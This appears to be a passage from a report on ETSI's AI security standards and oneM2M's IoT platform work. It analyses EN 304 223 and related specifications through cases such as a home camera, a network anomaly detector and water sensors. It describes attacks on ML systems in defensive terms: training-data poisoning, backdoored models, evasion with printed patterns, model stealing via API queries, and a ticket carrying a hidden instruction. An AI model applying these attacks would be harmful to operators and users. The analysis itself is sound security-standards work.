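The committee has a formal duty to advise and assist all other ETSI groups on securing AI, and to ensure that ETSI develops appropriate standards for it. Cadzow wants the committee to be a "gravitational well" for this work across ETSI, supplying general guidance that industry-specific groups can adapt. Its advice does not bind other ETSI groups, and its duty does not cover 3GPP or oneM2M, which are partnerships with other standards bodies.

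### The committee's documents

iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC*, a sales catalogue, counted 17 publications in May 2026 but left out two specifications from March. The next table lists 21, mostly from Cadzow's slides and ETSI's own pages. TR 104 029, a survey of organisations working on AI security that the committee updates at each meeting, is not included.

| Document | Published | Subject | Normative? |
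|---|---|---|---|
| TR 104 031 | February 2024 | Collaborative AI | No |
| TR 104 032 | February 2024 | Traceability of models | No |
| TR 104 067 | April 2024 | Framework for proofs of concept | No |
| TR 104 225 | April 2024 | Privacy | No |
| TR 104 062 | July 2024 | Manipulated images, voices and other identity media | No |
| TR 104 066 | July 2024 | Security testing | No |
| TR 104 222 | July 2024 | Mitigation strategies | No |
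| TR 104 048 | January 2025 | Data supply chain | No |
| TR 104 221 | January 2025 | Problem statement | No |
| TS 104 050 | March 2025 | Threat ontology | Yes |
| TR 104 030 | 2025 | Critical security controls | No |
| TR 104 051 | 2025 | AI in telecom | No |
| TR 104 065 | 2025 | Comparison of ETSI's work with the AI Act | No |
| TS 104 223, with guide TR 104 128 | 2025 | Baseline security requirements | TS only |
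| TS 104 224 | 2025 | Explicability and transparency | Yes |
| EN 304 223 | January 2026 | Baseline requirements as a European Standard | Yes |
| TS 104 158, parts 1 and 2 | March 2026 | Incident reporting | Yes |
| TS 104 033 | May 2026 | Computing platforms | Yes |
| TR 104 159 | 2026 | Harm from generative AI | No |

Documents with "GR SAI" in their number come from the ISG. The committee has updated several of them under new numbers. For example, GR SAI 001 became TS 104 050, and GR SAI 004 became TR 104 221. A contract that cites a GR SAI number may therefore refer to a superseded text. Cadzow's 2025 slides misprint the number of the problem statement, TR 104 221, as TR 102 221 in one place.

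### Defining the threats

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) starts from an ordinary threat tree, in which forgery is a kind of manipulation and manipulation is a kind of threat. This works for sorting single attacks, but ETSI notes that a tree cannot easily represent attacks that combine several steps. For instance, an attacker may have to intercept data before posing as an authorised user, and those two actions are on different branches.

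An ontology adds other relationships between the entries, such as "modifies" and "is modified by". ETSI describes a threat as a combination of an asset, a threat agent and an adverse action by that agent on the asset. A vulnerability combines a weakness with one or more threats that can exploit it.

In the attack on smart-home detectors by Nguyen and colleagues, the threat agent would be the infected camera, the asset would be the gateway's training data, and the adverse action would be mixing malicious traffic into normal traffic. The weakness would be that the gateway trains on traffic it has not properly filtered. In a tree, this attack would fall under corruption of information. An ontology can also record that the data affects a detector that other homes rely on, so the manufacturer can see how far the damage could spread.

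The document is normative, but this part of it mainly supplies definitions. These help a manufacturer because suppliers and customers can use the same terms in a risk analysis. The document also covers only "weak AI", software for specific, predefined reasoning tasks. That describes a fault detector well, but it is a poorer fit for a language model that reads tickets, writes code and changes configurations.

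The problem statement, whose life cycle and attack classes appeared earlier, examines three security properties: confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping the system working). Cadzow summarises the result by stage:

| Stage | Properties with AI-specific problems |
|---|---|
| Data acquisition and curation | Integrity |
| Model design and software build | None |
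| Training | All three |
| Testing | Availability |
| Deployment | All three |
| Upgrades | Integrity and availability |

The first row omits confidentiality, which is a serious problem for connected devices. A home camera's images need to stay confidential from the moment the camera takes them. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC (SAI); Privacy aspects of AI/ML systems* (2024) covers measures to protect privacy, so a camera maker should read it together with the problem statement. The real-world cases in the problem statement concern ad blockers, disguised malware, deepfakes, handwriting, voices and fake conversations, so it is more useful as a checklist of stages than as a source of IoT examples.

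### Data, models and tests

The data supply chain report covers how developers obtain training data. When ETSI began the work, it explained that suitable data is often hard to get, so developers turn to less suitable sources, and attackers can exploit this by tampering with the data. ETSI planned to review existing methods, regulations and protocols, then identify where standards for traceability, integrity and confidentiality were missing. A company that trains a fault detector on readings from customers' machines can apply this by recording which device supplied each reading and what happened to it afterwards. If a batch turns out to be false, the company can then remove it and retrain the detector.

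The traceability report addresses the same problem for finished models: who made a model, where it came from and whether someone has changed it. One technique is a watermark, a set of secret inputs that make the model give answers its owner chose in advance. If a rival's camera gives the same unusual answers, the owner has evidence of copying. But a watermark doesn't prevent copying, and a model with a valid watermark can still contain a backdoor.

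An engineer can use the mitigation report to find candidate defences but has to test them on the product, because results can conflict, as they did in the O-RAN experiments.

The security testing report is the place to start for those tests. In its plan for the report, ETSI gave several reasons why testing AI differs from testing ordinary software. One is the oracle problem. A tester needs to know the right answer to judge the system's answer, and with AI the right answer is not always known beforehand. If a gateway's intrusion detector raises an alarm about traffic from a new type of thermostat, the tester cannot call this a failure without finding out whether the traffic was harmless. Another is that a system that keeps learning may become less secure after it has passed its tests, so a manufacturer has to repeat them after retraining.

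None of these four reports is normative, so a buyer who wants a particular test or record of origin has to write it into the contract.

### Requirements for computing platforms

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) contains the committee's most detailed technical requirements for hardware and system software. They apply to platforms in data centres and in edge computing, where processing happens close to the devices. They clearly cover a factory server that runs models for hundreds of sensors, but not the sensors themselves. Mobile phones and embedded devices may use the requirements in adapted form.

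The platform has to start through a secure boot process, which checks its software before running it. The manufacturer has to disable external debug ports after production, a useful rule for equipment in unlocked cabinets. Remote login with full administrator rights is forbidden. On top of these general rules, ETSI defines seven services for AI:

| Service | Strength | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Protection in transmission and storage | Required | Keeps models and datasets confidential |
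| Protection during processing | Required | Runs models in isolated environments |
| Isolation of accelerators | Required | Prevents one customer from using another's share of a chip |
| Recovery of training | Required on platforms that train models | Resumes interrupted training without losing the results |
| Protection of logs | Required | Restricts access to records of AI activity |
| Detection of inference attacks | Recommended | Looks for evasion, model stealing and energy-latency attacks |
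| Bill of materials for models | Recommended | Keeps verifiable information about a model's training |

ETSI (2026) presents the specification as a set of mandatory requirements, but the parts that deal most directly with attacks on models are recommendations. Even support for checking a model's integrity before inference is recommended ("should") rather than required. That seems too lenient, given the earlier estimate that a small chip could run this check on a speech recogniser in about 13 milliseconds.

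Another recommendation is that the platform should be able to tie a model's decryption to a particular accelerator, so that a model file stolen from one gateway is useless on another. An attacker could still reconstruct parts of the model from the chip's emissions.

The training recovery service returns the system to the point when something visibly went wrong, which suits a power failure or a disruptive attack. Poisoning gives no such visible sign, so the service might restore a model that had been learning from false data for weeks. To undo that, the operator needs older versions of the model and a record of the training data, and the bill of materials helps with this.

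ETSI took the threat analysis unchanged from the ISG's report of February 2023, so it predates the over-the-air attacks on xApps and the attack on the biases of quantised models. Many of the safeguards would still make these attacks harder, but the analysis is not a complete list of current threats.

The platform specification's relationship with EN 303 645, ETSI's security standard for consumer IoT, is also unclear. The specification states that the IoT baseline requirements apply, yet it lists EN 303 645 as an informative reference, which its own rules describe as unnecessary for conformance. Of the 14 groups of EN 303 645 requirements in an overview table, only two have a matching clause, one is marked as not applicable, and 11 are blank. A gateway maker that already knows EN 303 645 has a head start, but will have to decide how many of those groups apply.

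### Reporting incidents

Several databases collect AI incidents, but they use different formats and there is no common way to find records across them. In March 2026, ETSI published two specifications for a shared system called AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE).

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) defines a decentralised directory. Each entry describes a resource, such as a database of incidents, in seven fields. The five required fields give the version of the format and the resource's type, name, address and contact. The other two give access restrictions and extra information. An entry can also point to another directory, which lets organisations copy and combine lists without a central operator. A group of mobile operators could run a closed directory for its members.

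ETSI expects three communities to use the system: independent collectors of incident reports, government authorities with national databases, and companies that handle vulnerabilities in their own AI products. Their needs differ, since a researcher may want to count harms across industries, while a vendor needs enough technical detail to fix a model.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines an incident report with 30 fields. It adapts the 29 criteria in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and adds a field for the format's version. Apart from the version field, seven fields are required. The next table shows those seven and some optional fields filled in for an invented case in which a load-balancing model overloads a cell.

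| Field | Required? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | Load-balancing model overloaded a cell |
| Description | Yes | The model sent most phones in the area to one cell for 20 minutes |
| Role of the AI system | Yes | Direct cause |
| Submitter | Yes | The operator, as user of the system |
| Supporting material | Yes | A link to the controller's logs |
| Severity | Yes | Incident |
| Type of harm | Yes | Critical infrastructure |
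| Date | No | 14 April 2026 |
| Product and version | No | The vendor's xApp, version 3.2 |
| Link to training data | No | Yes: the operator suspects a backdoor |
| Level of autonomy | No | High, with no human in the loop |
| Action taken | No | Mitigation: the operator restored the previous model |

An "incident" is an event in which an AI system led to actual harm, including disruption of critical infrastructure. An operator who finds the backdoor before it causes harm can report a "hazard" instead. Such reports can warn the vendor's other customers in time.

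However, a valid report can omit both the date and the product, so another operator might learn that a load-balancing model failed but not whether it runs the same model itself. There is also no separate field for the attack method. The announced third part, a "security container", may fill that gap.

The machine-readable format also needs work. The schema ETSI printed, a file that software would use to check reports, has placeholders instead of some web addresses and is missing commas, so a program cannot load it as it stands. The list of severities contains "incident" twice but omits "disaster", which the OECD includes. These mistakes are easy to correct, but if each developer corrects them separately, their systems may not exchange reports reliably.

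AICIE competes with ISO/IEC 25870, a working draft of an international standard that, according to NIST, turns the same OECD framework into a minimum set of data for incident reports. Because both formats are based on that framework, converting between them should be fairly easy. TC SAI told the International Telecommunication Union's security group about AICIE in August 2025, according to a liaison statement (ETSI, 2025).

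The specifications define how to share a report, but any duty to send one comes from a law or contract. A common format would be valuable for telecom even with few reports, because the published research on attacks comes from testbeds and emulators.

### Work in progress

On 1 July 2026, ETSI listed four documents as the committee's newest: the computing-platform specification, the two parts on incident reporting and the report on generative AI. The list did not include Part 3 of the incident series.

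In May 2025, Cadzow also listed two proposals that could matter to makers of connected devices. One would turn the privacy report into a specification with binding provisions, including some to ensure that data removed from an AI system cannot be recovered. Meeting those would be hard for a company with a model on thousands of cameras, because deleting a customer's images from the training set does not remove what the model learned from them. The other proposal is a report on functional safety that would identify what developers should do to keep an AI system working safely once it is in use.

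## What does ETSI's baseline standard require of a connected system?

The committee's broadest requirements are in EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. The standard covers any AI system intended for deployment, from a chatbot to the person detector in a home camera. It exempts only systems that academics build purely for research.

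### From a UK code to a European Standard

The text began as a British code of practice on AI cyber security. Cadzow traces it to a UK-led worldwide consultation, which Wired-Gov dates to 2024. The first ETSI version was TS 104 223 of April 2025, a Technical Specification with the same title. The approval procedure for the European Standard ran from September to December that year. The definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code", although ETSI neither identifies this code nor lists it among the references. Wired-Gov reports that the UK will soon update its code to match the new standard.

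ETSI (2025) counted 72 "trackable principles" in the specification, and the standard has 72 numbered provisions. The biggest change between the two is in the references. The specification listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including a draft safety framework from OpenAI and a software toolkit from Nvidia. A camera maker might reasonably have been unsure how to use either. The standard cites such material only as background. ETSI also dropped the word "appropriate" from the duty to control access to a model's online interface, which makes that duty slightly firmer.

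National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. In Estonia, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has been valid since 31 December 2025. The Slovenian edition of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) followed on 6 January. National publication is routine for a European Standard, so these dates are not evidence that companies follow the standard.

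### Requirements and recommendations

ETSI groups 13 principles into five phases and lists numbered provisions under each principle. Provisions with "shall" are requirements, and a company cannot claim to conform if it ignores one that applies to it. Provisions with "should" are recommendations, which companies are also expected to follow unless they are not appropriate, for example because of the type of model, according to ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published as TR 104 128.

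| Phase | Subjects of the principles | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Staff awareness, design, threats, human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | Information and support for users | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | Updates, monitoring | 3 | 5 |
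| Secure end of life | Disposal | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 principles | 49 | 23 |

Four of the 49 provisions with "shall" also contain a recommendation. The provisions use "shall" 59 times and "should" 28 times. Maintenance is the only phase with more recommendations than requirements, which is unfortunate because a device such as a camera may stay in use for ten years.

ETSI also defines five groups of people and organisations, including Developers, who create or adapt a model; System Operators, who deploy and maintain it; and Data Custodians, who control permissions for the data and look after its integrity. A camera company that trains its own detector, runs the update servers and keeps the training images has all three roles. If it buys a finished detector from a chip vendor, the vendor is the Developer and the camera company remains the System Operator.

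The household members are End-users. ETSI requires even them to protect sensitive data, such as training data, from unauthorised access, though an assessor can hardly check this in a private home.

The last group, Affected Entities, presumably includes a courier who walks past the camera. ETSI defines the group's members as "not directly affected" by the AI system, which contradicts the name and would exclude a visitor whom the camera wrongly reports as an intruder. This has little practical effect for now, because the only provision about the group recommends supporting its members during and after a security incident.

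### A home camera before it goes on sale

Suppose a company sells a camera whose person detector runs on the camera itself. The company built the detector by adapting a free image model with its own pictures, and it sends out a new version every three months. When the detector finds a person, the camera sends an alert and a short clip to the owner's phone.

Provision 5.1.3-1 requires the company to analyse threats and manage the risks. ETSI recommends covering attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (finding out whether a certain record was in that data). The list omits evasion, such as a burglar hiding behind a printed pattern, which is probably the first threat a buyer would think of. The company would add the burglar to its analysis, along with a rival who opens a camera to copy the model,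 an intruder on the update server, and the supplier of the free model.

ETSI's guide suggests recording the likelihood, severity and mitigation of each threat. An assessor can check that this record exists, that someone has reviewed it since the last important change, and that each threat has either a control or a decision to accept the risk.

Provision 5.1.3-1.3 lets the company accept risks by weighing the cost of a control against its own risk tolerance, so it might decide that a defence against printed patterns is too expensive. But under provision 5.1.3-2, Developers have to tell System Operators about threats they cannot resolve, and System Operators have to tell End-users. The household would then learn that certain patterns can hide a person from the camera. This may be the most useful provision for a buyer, and an assessor can check compliance by reading the manual. A company could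 make the odd argument that the duty does not apply because it was able to resolve the threat and chose not to.

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The company could prepare for attacks by training the detector on pictures of people carrying printed patterns and adding an infrared motion sensor. It could prepare for unexpected inputs by testing the camera in fog, in glare and with a dirty lens. If the detector crashes, the camera could record every movement until the detector restarts. The guide recommends documenting each control and writing a test case for it, so an assessor can trace a threat to its control and then to a test result. ETSI leaves open how good that result must be.

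The provision on hashes, 5.2.4-1.2, is much easier to check. It requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for model components that they make available to others. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint. An assessor can download the model, compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

ETSI says the hashes let others verify that a component is authentic, but a hash alone cannot do this. An intruder who controls the update server could replace both the model and its hash, and the two would still match. To prevent this, the company can sign each model with a secret key kept off the server and have the camera check the signature before installing the model. The standard doesn't mention signatures, although provision 5.2.1-2 requires processes and tools to authenticate assets.

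Provision 5.2.2-2 applies only if the company offers an application programming interface (API) to outside customers or partners, such as one that lets smart-home firms send pictures to an online copy of the detector. The company would then need controls against attacks through the API. ETSI gives rate limits as an example, and the guide's sample limit is "X requests per minute per user", with no value for X.

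The value of the rate limit makes a large difference. If copying the detector takes 100,000 queries, one account needs about 28 hours at 60 queries a minute. At 1,000 queries a day it needs 100 days, though an attacker with 100 accounts would still finish in one. An evasion attack that needs fewer than 1,000 queries would fit within one account's daily limit. The guide therefore also recommends looking for unusual patterns of use, such as sudden bursts of repetitive queries. For evidence that the limit works, the assessor could deliberately exceed it and see whether the interface refuses the extra requests.

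Provisions 5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2 require the Developer to test the model as part of a security assessment before release and the System Operator to test the system before deployment. Under provision 5.2.3-3, a company must also rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use, so it cannot rely on the published results for its free starting model. The standard only recommends using independent testers and checking whether the outputs allow someone to reverse engineer the model. A good test report would list the attacks, their strength, the results and the hash of the tested model, which lets the assessor confirm that the company tested the same model it sells.

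### Updates, monitoring and disposal

The company will have sent out 20 models after five years of quarterly releases, so an assessment at launch would cover only the first. Provision 5.4.1-1 requires Developers to provide security updates "where possible" and System Operators to deliver them. If updates are impossible, the Developer needs another plan for reducing the risk. System Operators also have to tell End-users before updating a model.

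The rules on retesting are less clear. ETSI recommends treating a "major" update as a new version and testing its security again, but doesn't define "major". Yet the testing requirement covers all models that a Developer releases, which surely includes a retrained detector. Under this stricter reading, an assessor would ask for 20 test reports, but a maker could call many of the updates minor and submit far fewer.

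ETSI (2026) has a separate specification, TS 104 008, which sets out a method for automated, continuing assessment of systems that keep changing. A camera company could apply this by running the same security tests on every new detector model and blocking its release if it does worse than its predecessor. The company also needs to be able to return to an earlier model, since a retrained one can contain a new fault. ETSI only recommends being able to restore a "known good state", but it requires the company to create, test and maintain a recovery plan. The company should carefully control which older models the camera accepts, because an attacker who can make it accept any old signed model could bring back a weakness that an update had removed.

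Monitoring has the weakest wording of the eight subjects. Provision 5.4.2-1 requires System Operators to log system and user actions, but the standard only recommends analysing the logs and tracking the model's performance, so a company could conform without reading its logs.

Monitoring a home camera's model is also difficult because uploading more footage would harm the household's privacy. The company could collect only the model version and a daily count of detections. If 10,000 cameras averaged 40 detections a day before an update and 30 after it, the company would have reason to investigate the update. These counts would not reveal one burglar who evaded the detector with a printed pattern, since the log would show no detection, just as it would for an empty garden. The company would have a better chance of noticing the evasion if it compared the detector's results with those of the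 camera's motion sensor. For either method, an assessor could ask to see an alert from the past year and what the staff did about it.

Provision 5.5.1-2 requires a Developer or System Operator that retires a model or system to involve the Data Custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The company can produce deletion records for its servers and proof that it has cancelled old keys, but it can't prove that a customer's switched-off camera has deleted its model. The duty also begins only when the company decides to retire the system, so it doesn't apply when a household sells a camera that the company still supports.

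Provision 5.5.1-1 is badly drafted. It requires a company that transfers or shares ownership of a model or training data to dispose of those assets securely. This makes sense after a sale, but taken literally, it would also require a company that starts sharing ownership with a partner to destroy assets it still partly owns.

### The same provisions for an operator's anomaly detector

For an anomaly detector in a mobile core network, the vendor is usually the Developer and the operator is usually the System Operator. The employees who read the alarms are the End-users. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 matters more here than for the camera because the detector may learn continuously from strangers' phones. The provision requires the company to check and clean data and inputs. ETSI also requires the company to repeat these steps when it revises a model because of continuous learning.

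Monitoring is also more practical, because an operator has staff on duty and can compare the detector's alarms with other records. The closest example in ETSI's guide is a financial fraud detector. A 20% jump in fraud signals starts an investigation, and the team isolates recent training data, finds skewed entries and returns to an earlier model. An attacker who has trained a network detector to ignore a botnet would cause fewer alarms, so an operator following this example needs to investigate drops too.

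If the detector can also disconnect phones, provision 5.1.2-6 requires the operator to assess the risk and grant only the permissions the job needs. The operator could let it disconnect up to ten phones an hour and require a person's approval for more. An assessor can test this limit without knowing anything about the model.

### What the consumer IoT standard adds

EN 303 645, the consumer IoT standard, also applies to the camera. It covers the device and its connections, while EN 304 223 covers the model and its data. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, Australia based its mandatory smart-device rules on the IoT standard, and those rules have been in effect since 4 March 2026.

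| Risk to the camera | EN 303 645 | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker logs in with a shared factory password | Prohibits universal default passwords | Requires suitable access controls, without mentioning passwords |
| An intruder sends a false update | Requires the device to verify updates that arrive over a network | Requires hashes for model components |
| Someone intercepts video on its way to the phone | Requires secure communication | Requires protection of sensitive data, without naming a method |
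| The free starting model contains a backdoor | No specific rule | Requires a risk assessment and new evaluations |
| False pictures enter the training data | No specific rule | Requires checks on the data and a record of public sources |
| A burglar uses a printed pattern | No specific rule | Requires the system to withstand attacks |
| The owner sells the camera | Requires a simple way to erase user data | Requires deletion only when the company retires the system |

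A camera maker needs both standards, because a robust detector is of little use if anyone can log in to the camera and switch it off. The standards may still leave a gap if the maker sends its model as a separate data file, because it could argue that the file isn't a software update and that the IoT standard's rules on verifying updates don't apply. Putting the model in the same signed package as the camera's other software avoids this ambiguity.

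Neither standard specifically addresses an attacker who reconstructs the model from the chip's emissions or flips bits in its memory. Both include general requirements to protect sensitive information, and an assessor could decide that these cover emissions, but a maker who never considered emissions would probably pass. Neither standard sets a minimum number of years for updates or a minimum accuracy. Without an accuracy minimum, a camera that misses one person in five when it isn't under attack could conform to both.

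### An attack of unspecified strength

The main weakness of EN 304 223 is that it requires a system to withstand attacks without specifying how strong the attacks are or how well the system must perform under them. For instance, the xApp that Gajjar and colleagues attacked stayed accurate under their universal pattern at a strength of 0.1 but not at 0.5. Two testers could therefore both cite provision 5.1.2-2 and disagree about whether the xApp is robust, if one stopped at 0.1 and the other went on to 0.5.

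This can make the less careful company look better. Suppose one camera maker tests its detector only with slightly rotated pictures, and the detector finds 97% of the people in them. Another maker tests its detector with printed patterns designed to defeat it, and the detector finds 60%. The second camera may well be more robust, but its reported score is lower. Provision 5.1.2-2 therefore falls short of ETSI's own guidance that requirements should be testable.

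ETSI also concedes in provision 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls. ETSI doesn't say what the risk is higher than, but presumably means ordinary software. The concession is consistent with the research on broken defences. It is hard to reconcile with Cadzow's statement, in Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design. The standard's text is the better guide for buyers.

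The standard sets no numerical pass mark, for good reasons. No single figure could apply to a camera, a network and a chatbot, because the strength of a change to an image has no equivalent in a trouble ticket that contains a hidden instruction. A pass mark could also become obsolete as soon as researchers found a better attack, and companies might tune their models to the official test. The general wording lets vendors, integrators and operators work from one list. A camera maker can ask its chip vendor and its cloud company for evidence on the same provisions, which is cheaper for everyone than a separate questionnaire from each customer.

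These are good reasons not to set a universal pass mark, but they don't explain why a company need not disclose how it tested. ETSI could require every Developer to state which attacks it tried, how strong they were and how the system performed. That would work for any kind of AI and let buyers compare similar products.

TR 104 128 gives only limited help with this. It offers many practical measures for each provision, but its four scenarios are a chatbot, the fraud detector, a provider of large language models and a small organisation with an open large language model. The fraud detector scenario is the most useful to a camera maker because that system also has to resist evasion, poisoning and copying, but it does not cover printed patterns or physical tampering. ETSI says the guide can inform a test plan, but verifying conformity with each provision is outside its scope.

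That task belongs to TS 104 216, on conformance assessment. EN 304 223 already refers to it as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the provisions. However, Wired-Gov's report on the new standard described TS 104 216 as still in development, and ETSI's list of the committee's newest documents on 1 July 2026 did not include it. It is unclear from ETSI's short description whether the document will set attack strengths or accept whatever test the company chose. The IoT standard already has a test specification, TS 103 701, which ETSI published in 2021.

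In the meantime, an assessor can take measures of robustness from another ETSI report, TR 103 910. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, the report provides metrics for robustness and security and describes risk-based testing, which concentrates on the failures that would do the most harm. A large buyer, such as a housing association that wants 5,000 cameras, can also write its own pass mark into the contract. It might require the detector to find at least 90% of people carrying any of 50 printed patterns, at distances of two to ten metres, by day and by night. An independent tester should choose the patterns and keep them secret until the test, so that the maker can't train the detector on them.

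## How does oneM2M connect IoT platforms to the ETSI group's work?

oneM2M is a partnership of eight standards bodies that includes ETSI. On an IoT platform that follows its specifications, everything is a "resource", a record with an address, attributes and rules on who may read or change it. A sensor's reading is a resource, and so is the application that uses it. oneM2M is now designing resources for datasets and models too, so the platform will hold much of what an attacker would want to alter. When this work began in 2021, oneM2M named ETSI's ISG SAI as the group to follow on the security of models.

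### The promise in WI-0105

oneM2M agreed the work item, WI-0105, in June 2021 and revised it in April 2023. The revised text, oneM2M's *System enhancements to support AI capabilities* (2023), lists nine supporters: Deutsche Telekom, Nokia, Orange, Hyundai Motors, Convida Wireless, Exacta GSS, SBS, Hansung University and the Korean research institute KETI.

oneM2M planned two kinds of output. The first was a Technical Report on uses of AI and on the functions that a oneM2M platform lacked. The second was a set of change requests to existing specifications, and only these could create requirements for platform makers. In April 2023, the table for them was still empty, and oneM2M listed the report, TR-0068, as the only new document.

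The work item also promises to take account of four outside activities:

- ETSI's STF 584, on AI for IoT systems. An STF is a Specialist Task Force, a team that ETSI sets up for a limited job.
- ETSI's ISG SAI, on the security of models.
- 3GPP's SA2, the group responsible for the architecture of mobile networks, on AI functions in the 5G core.
- AIStar, a South Korean research project on data management and interoperability.

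The promise concerning ISG SAI is one line long and names no document, threat or deadline, so oneM2M's engineers could have kept it by reading the group's reports and deciding that none affected the platform. The revision refers to the ISG because it came eight months before the group became a Technical Committee.

### What ETSI's IoT committee had proposed

STF 584 almost certainly produced two reports for SmartM2M, the ETSI committee for communication between machines. The reports mention a task force without giving its number, but their subject and dates match those of STF 584.

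ETSI's *SmartM2M; AI for IoT* (TR 103 675, 2020) describes three prototypes, one of which detects faulty sensors. An application specifies that a sensor's readings should lie between 10 and 100. When the sensor reports 200, the platform detects the fault and alerts the application. But it also stores the 200 as an ordinary reading, so a program that later collects training data would collect it along with the good values. The platform also would not detect an attacker who reports 95 when the true value is 40, because 95 is within the specified range.

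The companion study, ETSI's *SmartM2M; Artificial Intelligence and the oneM2M architecture* (TR 103 674, 2021), contains two ideas that would make poisoning harder. One is a platform service that records how trustworthy each device is. The record would include the device's supplier, certification, security features, and history of breakdowns and software updates. An application could ask for a rating such as "low", "medium" or "high" before using the device's data. The rating would expose a neglected sensor, but a well-maintained one that an attacker had just taken over would still have a good rating.

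The other idea is to compare a reading with independent evidence. If a sensor reports rain, a camera should show people with umbrellas. An engine's fuel supply, speed and exhaust temperature should be consistent with each other. An attacker who falsified one of these values would then have to falsify the others to match. ETSI also suggests tracing each decision back to the data behind it, which would help a company find the source of a wrong prediction.

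Neither SmartM2M report cites ISG SAI or its documents, although the group had been working within ETSI since 2019. The reports mostly treat bad data as the result of faults. However, they encouraged oneM2M to address AI in its work programme, and WI-0105 followed four months after the second report.

### What reached TR-0068

ETSI published the study TR-0068, *AI enablement to oneM2M*, in August 2023. It describes eight main uses of AI, including delivery robots and a virtual shop, and derives 17 potential requirements from them. For example, a platform should be able to create training datasets, enlarge them with altered copies of the data, retrain models on a schedule and send models to devices. None of the requirements covers protecting a model against copying or tampering, or checking for deliberately false training data.

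The report's 11 references include both SmartM2M reports, two Wikipedia articles and a Forbes article about the metaverse. None are from ISG SAI, although it had published its framework for computing platforms six months earlier. The references also include no documents from 3GPP, another group on WI-0105's list.

SmartM2M clearly influenced TR-0068, which describes the detection of fires and vandalised cars in video almost word for word as SmartM2M did. But this is the only one of SmartM2M's nine topics among the eight main uses. oneM2M left out fault detection, trust records and comparison with independent evidence, all of which would have helped a platform recognise false readings.

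An annex adds 20 uses from STF 601, another ETSI task force, which studied how people and machines can make use of IoT data. False data comes up often. In one example, an operator cannot confirm a fire alarm from a remote sensor, and by the time a second sensor raises the alarm half an hour later, the fire is out of control. The annex recommends that farms use redundant sensors to confirm each other's readings, and that data from all devices on building sites should be secure and its integrity guaranteed. oneM2M didn't turn any of these remarks into potential requirements. Most of them concern broken or badly configured sensors rather than attacks, though a second sensor would help against both.

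One of the 17 requirements even creates a new opportunity for attackers, because it has the platform correct cheap sensors automatically by learning from more accurate reference sensors nearby. Suppose a cold store is at 4 °C and has three reference sensors. Two report 4 °C, but an attacker controls the third, which reports −2 °C. If the platform simply averages them, it gets 2 °C and adjusts the cheap sensor to read two degrees too low. An alarm set to go off above 5 °C would then stay silent until the store was warmer than 7 °C, even though the attacker never tampered with the sensor that controls it.

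The design in TR-0068 has a list of reference devices for each sensor and a range of acceptable values, but no rule for a reference device that disagrees with the others. Using the median instead of the average would solve the problem in this example, because the median is still 4 °C.

### One model's path through the platform

TR-0068 illustrates how to create a dataset with an example that uses data from a flow meter, a weather service and a water-quality sensor. A water company could use these sources to train a model that predicts when its water will become too cloudy. The model would run on a gateway at a pumping station, and another application would close a valve when the model gives a warning.

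oneM2M's security specification, TS-0003, deals with identity, access rights and encrypted transport. ETSI describes the result as secure exchange of information from end to end, with access control that can adapt as conditions change. These protections apply at every step, but they protect against different things from one step to the next.

#### Storing the readings

The water-quality sensor registers with the platform, proves its identity and sends its readings over an encrypted connection, so an outsider can't pose as the sensor or change a reading in transit. The platform stores each value with its arrival time.

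As with the core functions of a mobile network, these measures don't ensure that the reading is true. An attacker could infect the sensor's software or hold its probe in a cup of clean water, and the authenticated sensor would report a false value.

#### Building the dataset

The company's data scientist asks the platform for a training dataset. Access rights determine whose readings the scientist may use. The platform then combines the readings from the three sources by time. The sources rarely report at the same moment, so most cells in the resulting table are empty. The scientist can fill them with the latest known value. The next table shows the filled values for turbidity, a measure of cloudiness, using the figures in TR-0068's illustration.

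| Time | Flow | Temperature | Turbidity as reported | Turbidity after filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | | 20.3 | | |
| 03:03 | | | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 03:05 | 20.2 | | | 2.3 |
| 03:13 | | | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 03:45 | 30.3 | | | 2.5 |
| 04:00 | | 18.7 | | 2.5 |

The reading from 03:13 appears in three of the six rows. If an attacker had changed it to 0.5, half of the training rows would show very clear water. Filling the gaps with the mean, the other method that TR-0068 mentions, would spread a smaller error across all four empty cells. A sensor that reports rarely can therefore strongly influence the training data.

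Scheduled retraining adds to the risk. TR-0068 suggests building a new model every week or whenever the number of datasets reaches 100. An attacker who knows the schedule can send false readings just before training starts. If the amount of data triggers training, a hijacked sensor might be able to start it early by reporting more often.

#### Registering the model

oneM2M is working out how to store and deploy models in a second study, TR-0071. Jeong, Kim and Jung (2025), in *Updates on model management interface*, proposed changes to its draft after building the functions into Mobius 4, a oneM2M platform. Their text is a contribution from KETI, which oneM2M's members can accept, alter or reject.

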